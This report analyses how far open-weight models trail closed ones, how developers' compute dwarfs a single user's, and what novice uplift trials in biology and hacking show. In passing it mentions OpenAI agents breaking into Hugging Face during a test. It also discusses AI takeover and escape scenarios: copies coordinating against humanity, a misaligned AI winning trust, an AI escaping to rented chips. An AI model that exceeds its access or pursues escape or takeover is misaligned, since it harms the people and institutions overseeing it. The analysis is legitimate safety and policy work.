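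The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for a test they know. The private figure is probably closer to what users would notice on unfamiliar work, although it rests on only eight benchmarks. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

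Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are closer to half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos, Anthropic's restricted June model, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks), though neither model completed the hardest one. That puts Kimi about five months behind Mythos.

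All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available outside its developer, or at least when outsiders can test it. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The Mythos dates allow a rough estimate of the full delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general release, and Kimi's weights came out 253 days after Anthropic began using Mythos internally. That puts the wait from first internal use to a downloadable equivalent at a little over eight months, or less if another open-weight model got there sooner. This estimate is imperfect because the first Mythos and Fable 5 were different models, but it is much longer than 64 days.

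An ordinary user may not be able to run a downloadable model at home. Amazon Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even if the model were shrunk to four bits per parameter, as is common. The RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A user would have to rent larger machines or pay a company that already runs the model.

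Smaller models do fit on such a card. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the best of them matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. Developers of small models may tune them for well-known benchmarks, so the lag on real work was probably longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it may no longer hold now that the leading open-weight models have become so large.

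Falling prices widen access faster than better home computers do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two.

The price of the best model falls more slowly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives Fable 5.1's price in September as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 was therefore only 20% cheaper ten weeks later, though it was a better model. Buyers who accept a slightly worse model can save more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on another Artificial Analysis index and cost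 60% as much.

Cheaper AI helps developers as well as ordinary users. If the cost of running a model falls by 80%, an ordinary user and a company with a vastly larger budget can both buy five times as much work for the same money. The ratio between the amounts they can buy stays the same, but the absolute difference grows fivefold.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A four-month lag measures how long others take to match the leaders' achievements, not how much the leaders have achieved since. If the leaders progress twice as fast, the same lag will put them twice as far ahead.

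One way to turn months into ability is to look at the length of tasks that models can do, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Suppose the leaders' task length doubles every D months, and open-weight models reach each level L months later. At any moment the leaders' task length, divided by the open-weight models', is

2^(L/D)

Mozilla applied this kind of reasoning to METR's data on task lengths. It found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore manage tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as open models could. When a closed model could manage 12-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, the best open model could manage tasks of about 7 hours.

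The table shows how the gap changes if the lag stays at 4.4 months. The first row is close to Mozilla's figures. The others are hypothetical, and in the last one the leaders have doubled their pace.

| Leaders' doubling time | Leaders' task length | Open-weight task length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 5.5 months | 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 20.4 hours |
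| 2.75 months | 48 hours | 15.8 hours | 32.2 hours |

The lag in months is the same in all three rows. From the first row to the second, the ratio between the lengths of task that leading and open-weight models can do also stays the same, but the difference grows from under a working day to about two and a half working days. In the third row, open-weight models can do tasks only about a third as long as the leading models can.

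METR's finding about Anthropic is a reason to take the third row seriously, although it concerned one company and did not measure task length in this way. But Mozilla found that open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI's two estimates also don't suggest that a month of lag now represents more points than it used to. The gap in ability could grow while the lag stays the same, but the public data don't establish that this has happened.

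Those data leave out unreleased models, where a sudden acceleration would first appear. Averages can also miss the abilities that matter most for security. Two models could score within a few points of each other on an index even if only one of them can find a weakness in a cryptographic system. That model may give its owner something nobody else has, even if the other model almost finds the weakness, because almost finding it is of no use.

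### Whether a wide gap makes people safer

The usual argument for delaying public access to the most capable models is that people could misuse them. Developers can block dangerous requests to a closed model, watch for abuse and close accounts. As AISI points out, users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, governments and companies get advance notice of which capabilities will soon be available without those protections.

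The cryptographic weaknesses show how useful that notice could be. The companies intend to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and the US government has asked others to speed up too. Releasing the models and methods immediately would have helped attackers before most organisations could respond. But secrecy may not last long, since the two companies made their discoveries separately and the joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones. A few months' notice also helps only people who hear about the danger and can act on it in time.

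The argument against a wide gap is that the people with access to the most capable systems could misuse them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse, but sufficiently capable AI systems might do much of their work. One danger they describe is that company executives or heads of government could gain exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Their opponents would then have no comparable systems to help them resist, and might not know that such systems existed.

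A human coup is not an AI takeover as long as people stay in charge of the AI systems, but both become easier when very capable AI works in secret for a few people with a lot of resources. Checks such as independent monitoring and requiring several people to approve important decisions might help stop either one. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups so that no single group has a decisive advantage.

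AI Futures Notes makes a broader case against delaying public release while development and internal use continue. It argues that a large gap between internal and public models lets AI progress outpace society's ability to understand it, and denies people outside the company useful tools for safety research, public debate and defence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario describes an extreme version, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials can see how rapid progress is, while the public's models are months behind. By the time anyone else understands what is happening, an AI with the wrong goals has the trust of both the company and the government.

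According to the post, catastrophic misuse of Mythos-level models is unlikely, and Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. Its view on future models is more mixed. A delay would probably reduce misuse in the short term, but the effect over one to five years is unclear, because early release lets people discover dangers and gives more defenders access. The answer also depends on the kind of misuse. Biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but developers can block dangerous biological requests with less disruption to defenders.

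A cautious government might want to keep public models permanently well behind the best models, so that defenders always had an advantage. The post argues that this would be burdensome and fragile, because everyone would have to maintain the discipline for years, and if it failed, there would be a sudden jump in what anyone could do. But releasing models also helps competitors, who can use them in their own research and train on the models' outputs. The post calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, since it would speed up the race that makes companies careless.

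Some laws may create a bad incentive for developers to withhold their best models from the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about catastrophic risks before publicly releasing a frontier model. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for putting the most compute-intensive models on the European market. AI Futures Notes warns that such rules could delay public release without restricting internal use. A company could then comply by using its best model only internally, though it would give up the revenue from selling it.

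The post therefore suggests slowing internal deployment too. Its author would prefer companies to release models that are nearly able to automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. Outsiders could then find problems while a model was doing ordinary work for customers, before it helped to design its successor. The author partly accepts the objection that internal use helps a developer check whether a model's goals are safe, but would rather the checking began somewhere with less at stake. The author is tentative about all of this and expects to be open to changing position.

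This argument is more convincing about internal use than about the benefits of public release. If the worst mistakes could happen inside a company, holding a model back from customers does little to prevent them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, did so during a test. But letting everyone use the model wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Millions of people could use it to write programs and letters without learning anything about how its developer's agents behave or what permissions they have.

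Outside evaluators with access to the company can examine those things directly, without a dangerous model being released to everyone. But the public still has to trust conclusions whose main evidence it cannot see, as with METR's redacted assessment. Release is also a limited way to spread power, because an ordinary user gets the same model as the developer, but the developer keeps the chips to run it on a scale beyond any personal budget.

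## Compute: one user against a developer

A trained model has to do a new round of arithmetic with its parameters for each token it writes, so someone with more chips can get more tokens out of the same model in a day. A company can use the extra chips to run many copies on separate tasks, to run fewer copies faster, or to let each copy reason for longer before it answers.

A developer can use the same chips to run many copies of a model or to run fewer copies faster. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, gives an example with a very large hypothetical model and 1,000 chips of a type that might exist in 2027. If every chip held the whole model and served 440 copies at once, the developer could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If it spread the model over groups of ten chips instead, it could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each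 copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would be only about a fifteenth as many tokens a second. A user with a single gaming card faces the same trade-off with far less computing power.

### From chips to digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could run. A digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do:

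digital workers = tokens the chips produce in a day ÷ tokens that match one working day

AI companies use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 2025 calculation put OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million. About 480,000 of these (44%) were running models, and the rest were training new ones or running experiments.

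Epoch AI estimated the daily output of those 480,000 chips in two ways. For the hardware estimate, it assumed that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which left about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate started from the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT sent each day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for customers who build the models into their own software, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of about 19 trillion.

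Converting tokens into human work is harder. One method is to count a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, which makes 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other method is to use METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million.

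| Conversion | Tokens per working day | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 | About 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million | About 2.4 million |

Combining the methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, and even so it may be too narrow. Some earlier writers divided a company's compute by a rough figure for the human brain, 10^15 operations a second. For OpenAI that gives only about 100,000 workers, which is below the whole range. (The post says this is about 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

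The estimate covers only tasks the AI can do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. If a model can't do some essential part of a job, running more copies of it may not help. This limit still applied in November 2026, when Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

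For tasks that AI can do, 7 million digital workers would amount to more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. The leading AI companies together have about 10,000 staff, by a rough count in the same post, and not all of them are researchers. A company that put its digital workers on AI research would therefore have hundreds of times as many workers as the whole field has now, at least for the parts of research that AI can handle. Spread across the world economy, the 7 million would make up less than 1% of the workforce.

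### How the fleets have grown

OpenAI had more chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December of that year:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
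| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is more than 50% higher than the 1.1 million in the October calculation. The two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of the increase may come from better information. OpenAI has since disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years.

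In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and running models. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 870,000. If nothing else in the calculation changed, that much compute would produce about 34 trillion tokens a day, or the work of some 13 million digital workers. This update is rough because newer models may need different amounts of arithmetic per token and different numbers of tokens per task.

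Growth continued in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their computing power during the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Counting chips this way probably understates the growth in the number of digital workers. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved faster. By Epoch AI's newer measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

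### One gaming card

An ordinary user can run a small model at home at about 150 tokens a second. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), the benchmark of a laptop with an RTX 4050 card recorded a steady 132. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports speeds on an RTX 4060 Ti that range from 57, for a model with 7 billion parameters, to 329 for one with half a billion. A card that ran day and night at 150 would produce

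150 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 13 million tokens a day

OpenAI's 19 trillion is roughly 1.5 million times as much.

By the same conversions, the card would equal 54 digital workers based on the speed of human thought, or between 2 and 16 based on METR's tasks. But the METR conversion came from tasks that GPT-5 could finish, and a model that runs this fast at home is much weaker and might fail at many of them however long it ran. The card might replace several people at sorting emails but nobody at difficult programming.

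The figure of 150 also depends on the user making one request at a time. A card can process many requests together because it can use the same parameters for all of them. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports about 4,700 tokens a second from an RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs about $2,000, when a model with 8 billion parameters handled 64 requests at once. At that rate the card would write about 400 million tokens a day, and OpenAI's lead would shrink to a factor of about 47,000.

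OpenAI also handles its requests in batches, so 47,000 is the fairer figure for comparing amounts of text. But the small model needs only about 16 billion operations per token, far fewer than GPT-5, so the gap in operations is again about 1.5 million. This matches the first answer so closely partly by luck, since 10^25 operations a day is a round number.

The user could pay for a better model instead. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens written, $200 a month buys about 170,000 tokens a day, before any charge for the text the model reads. Even by the most generous conversion, that is less than one digital worker. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million, 19 trillion tokens a day would cost $190 million.

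*The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, the user could afford OpenAI's 2025 output in about seven and a half to eleven years, but by then OpenAI would have advanced beyond that level.

### Two projections of a large AI population

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by numbers alone. He considered only whether they would win if they all tried, not whether they would want to.

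His projection supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Training takes 10^30 operations, and one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second. With as much computing power as it used for training, the company could then run the AI for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects they could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them. He thinks they could make up for having no bodies by recruiting people and operating robots.

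A company that had spent nearly everything on training couldn't afford to run all these copies at once. The reply is that investors would soon put up as much money again for something so valuable. Coordination is a bigger difficulty. Karnofsky thinks AIs developed in similar ways might well cooperate more easily with one another than with people, but he admits this isn't clear. If the 300 million AIs worked for rival companies and had different goals, they would not act together as one force, though copies of a single model might share their goals.

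The *AI 2027* forecast raises a similar worry with fewer AIs. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and so getting through a year of thinking in about a week.

| | Karnofsky's projection | Dean's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Around 2036 | End of 2027 |
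| Ability of each copy | About that of a skilled person | Far beyond any person |
| Speed of each copy | About human speed | About 50 times human speed |
| Compute for the copies | As much as training used | 6% of the company's fleet, about 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Number of copies | Several hundred million | About 1 million |

Dean's detailed table for late 2027 gives lower figures than the headline, with 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second. Together they would write 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than OpenAI's estimated output in 2025. So the projection depends mostly on each token being worth far more, because a superintelligent AI would be writing it, rather than on AI producing much more text.

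The hardware part of Dean's forecast has held up well so far. Dean predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million. Dean also predicted that the leading company would use an average of 1 million during the year, which fits OpenAI's growth from about 400,000 to 1.7 million. These results are much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027. Dean describes the section on how a company would divide its compute as a best guess, and says that the later sections depend heavily on the rapid progress in *AI 2027*.

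Karnofsky's projection requires a less capable AI but much more compute. If each copy used 10^14 operations a second, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run at most about 17 million copies, with every chip working at full speed. The main thing missing was an AI that could do everything a remote worker can.

### Whether compute would remain a barrier

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. He guesses that roughly one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI from scratch and to run it with a person's ability and speed.

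Byrnes explained the estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. At one arithmetic operation per signal, he gets at most 10^14 operations a second. An RTX 4090, a top gaming card at the time, can do 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes thinks that much computing is more than enough, because programmers who understood how the brain learns wouldn't have to imitate its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

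Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC from 2023 would be enough to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years making it efficient. The median requirement in 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's limit, although the Metaculus question used an easier test that a huge, inefficient model might pass.

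There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Joe Carlsmith's report, which Byrnes started from, allowed up to 100 operations per signal. One commenter objected that gaming cards reach their top speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more compute to make up for it. In 2024 he raised his upper limit on the brain's stored information from 10 gigabytes to 100, more than the card's memory can hold, but he kept the 75%.

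If Byrnes is right, compute would be a weak barrier. He expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligent AI, and that governments would gain little from watching the largest data centres. A developer would still have over a million times as much compute as an ordinary user, but the user could own an AI as able as a great scientist. Byrnes thinks one or a few such AIs might be enough to create a deadly pandemic. He doubts that large organisations would reliably use their own AIs to prevent this, since they already fail to stop dangerous research on viruses.

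Nobody has yet built such an AI. Byrnes compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to find for over a century but which might still turn out to be simple. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This makes it easier to believe that the missing idea will be found, but it also counts against his view that language models will be little more than useful tools in finding it.

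Compute would be a much stronger barrier if AI research depended on large experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and something that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. In Dean's forecast, experiments take up 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 35% by the end of 2027. Running the AI researchers never takes more than about 6%, because running more of them would use up chips needed for their experiments. OpenAI's spending is consistent with this, since most of its research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training of its models, according to Epoch AI.

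By Dean's figures, the company would have about 5 million H100-equivalents for experiments alone. An AI that escaped to a few rented machines might have excellent ideas for improving itself but no way to test most of them, and an ordinary user would have the same problem. But an AI working inside the developer could already be using the experimental chips, so a shortage of compute would do little to stop it. Dean expects experiments to be a bottleneck but still projects superintelligence within the company by the end of 2027.

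Byrnes and Dean disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Byrnes thinks the important discoveries will come from people who try ideas on toy models and publish the results. An ordinary user could do that today. So far the most capable systems have come from companies with very large numbers of chips, which supports Dean's view for language models but doesn't show what a different kind of AI would need.

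### Chips outside the leading developers

The five developers with the largest fleets probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold, about 16 million were working if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The later estimate's medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the total. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, smaller developers' products, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

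Even an AI that controlled every chip at OpenAI would therefore have had only a small share of the world's total. Other companies and governments could have used the rest against it, possibly with AI systems of their own. Karnofsky thinks such a balance of power would fail if the AIs on different sides cooperated against people. Byrnes thinks the chips outside the leading developers are themselves a danger, because millions of them could each run an AI as capable as a person.

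OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud providers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Renting gives the data centre's owner some power to cut a customer off.

The share of AI compute outside the leading developers may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

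## Practical skill: what trials with novices show

An AI can produce more answers with more compute, but someone still has to act on those answers to get a result. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary tools such as web search. Much of the research on uplift is in biology, because an AI that could guide an untrained person through laboratory work might also help that person make a dangerous pathogen, the threat for which RAND could not rule out extinction.

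### Why good answers may not be enough

Laboratory work relies partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Some of it is muscle memory, and some is judgement that an expert could explain but seldom does. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates how long different skills take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months. Learning to work out why an experiment has failed, when no manual describes the problem, takes years.

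The user also has to know what to ask. A trained biologist can describe a strange result precisely and may notice when the AI's explanation makes no sense, but a novice may not realise the result is strange. For this reason, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit from AI more than complete novices.

Tests of AI models often leave out these difficulties. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and notes that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether it could help a beginner complete the laboratory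 work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use web search alone and 77 to use web search plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone and received no technical instruction, but everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. The staff who assessed their work did not know which participants had access to the models.

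The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Web search only | Web search and AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

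The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between. The estimate is imprecise because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

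The secondary results favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, counts 17 steps in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and puts the AI group ahead on 16.)

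Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that the AI of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and is unlikely to have tripled their chances.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which are hard to convey in text.

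### Bad hands or bad advice

The novices' lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviews the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on a task whose first step was planning, which people could do entirely on a computer.

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Among the people who requested materials, the success rate was therefore

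29/60 with a workable plan × 12/29 successful in the laboratory = 12/60, or 20%

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and the second fraction had stayed the same, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge they can't know how the others would have done with the right plan. But the models often gave incorrect advice on a problem that required no manual skill, and better models could fix that even if users became no more skilful.

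Some of this has already happened. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Models have also improved at judging physical work from photographs, which could matter because 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score on a test about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

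There appears to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, so a larger uplift today is a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction. METR (2026) published a senior author's reflections on the earlier trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during it. The author wants such trials about every six months, and on that schedule at least one more should already have finished.

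UK AISI has reported more worrying results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Writing a plan is only the first part of the work. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but their success alone doesn't show how much AI helped. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

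### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

AI made a much bigger difference in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours to work on some of them. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, using AI for some questions and not for others. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each.

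After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

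On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, so this doesn't show that AI gave the novices a virologist's expertise. AI made no clear difference on one longer task for which the researchers had given all the novices the key scientific paper, perhaps because AI is less valuable to people who already have the right source.

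The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for correct answers, whereas Hong and colleagues required a physical result that depended on many answers and actions. Even a large improvement in answers can leave the final success rate close to zero. Suppose a project required three correct answers in a row, each as hard as the average question in the computer-based study, with no chance to correct a mistake. The chance of getting all three right would be

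- without AI: 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000
- with AI: 0.17³, or about 1 in 200

AI would make success roughly 40 times as likely, but a trial with 77 people in each group would most likely record no successes in either. Real projects allow more room for error than this because people can notice mistakes and try again, as they could in the laboratory trial, though noticing mistakes is one of the skills that novices lack.

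Some work, such as attacking software, happens entirely on computers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Some ordinary users could afford that, and the work requires no laboratory or manual skill. It still requires someone who knows how to set the model to work, and in this case researchers did that.

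Novices have found computer-based attacks much harder. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, in which 157 people, half of them with access to AI, attempted a series of hacking challenges. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole attack, and hardly anyone finished the more difficult ones with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. AI helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps because it gave them enough confidence or background knowledge to continue.

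The RAND trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models from 2025, so better models may explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's result. Another difference is that people in the RAND trial tried to carry out attacks with AI's help, while in Epoch AI's experiment the model did the work itself. Skilled people had set it up, so a novice's misunderstandings could not interfere.

### What the trials show about misuse

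The laboratory trial is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn a typical novice into a competent virologist within two months. The participants even had advantages that an ordinary user lacks, including a working laboratory and models without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Someone acting alone would also have to obtain equipment and materials, which the trial did not test, and combine tasks that the researchers kept separate and partly simplified.

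In other ways the trial may understate the danger. The sessions totalled 156 hours, less than four weeks of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study between them. Jia and colleagues argue that this kind of inexperience offers little protection, because basic skills are quick to learn and causing harm may not require the expert judgement that takes years to develop. A person determined to cause harm could practise for longer than eight weeks or already have some training. The average result for 77 students is also a poor guide to what the most capable person among millions of users could do.

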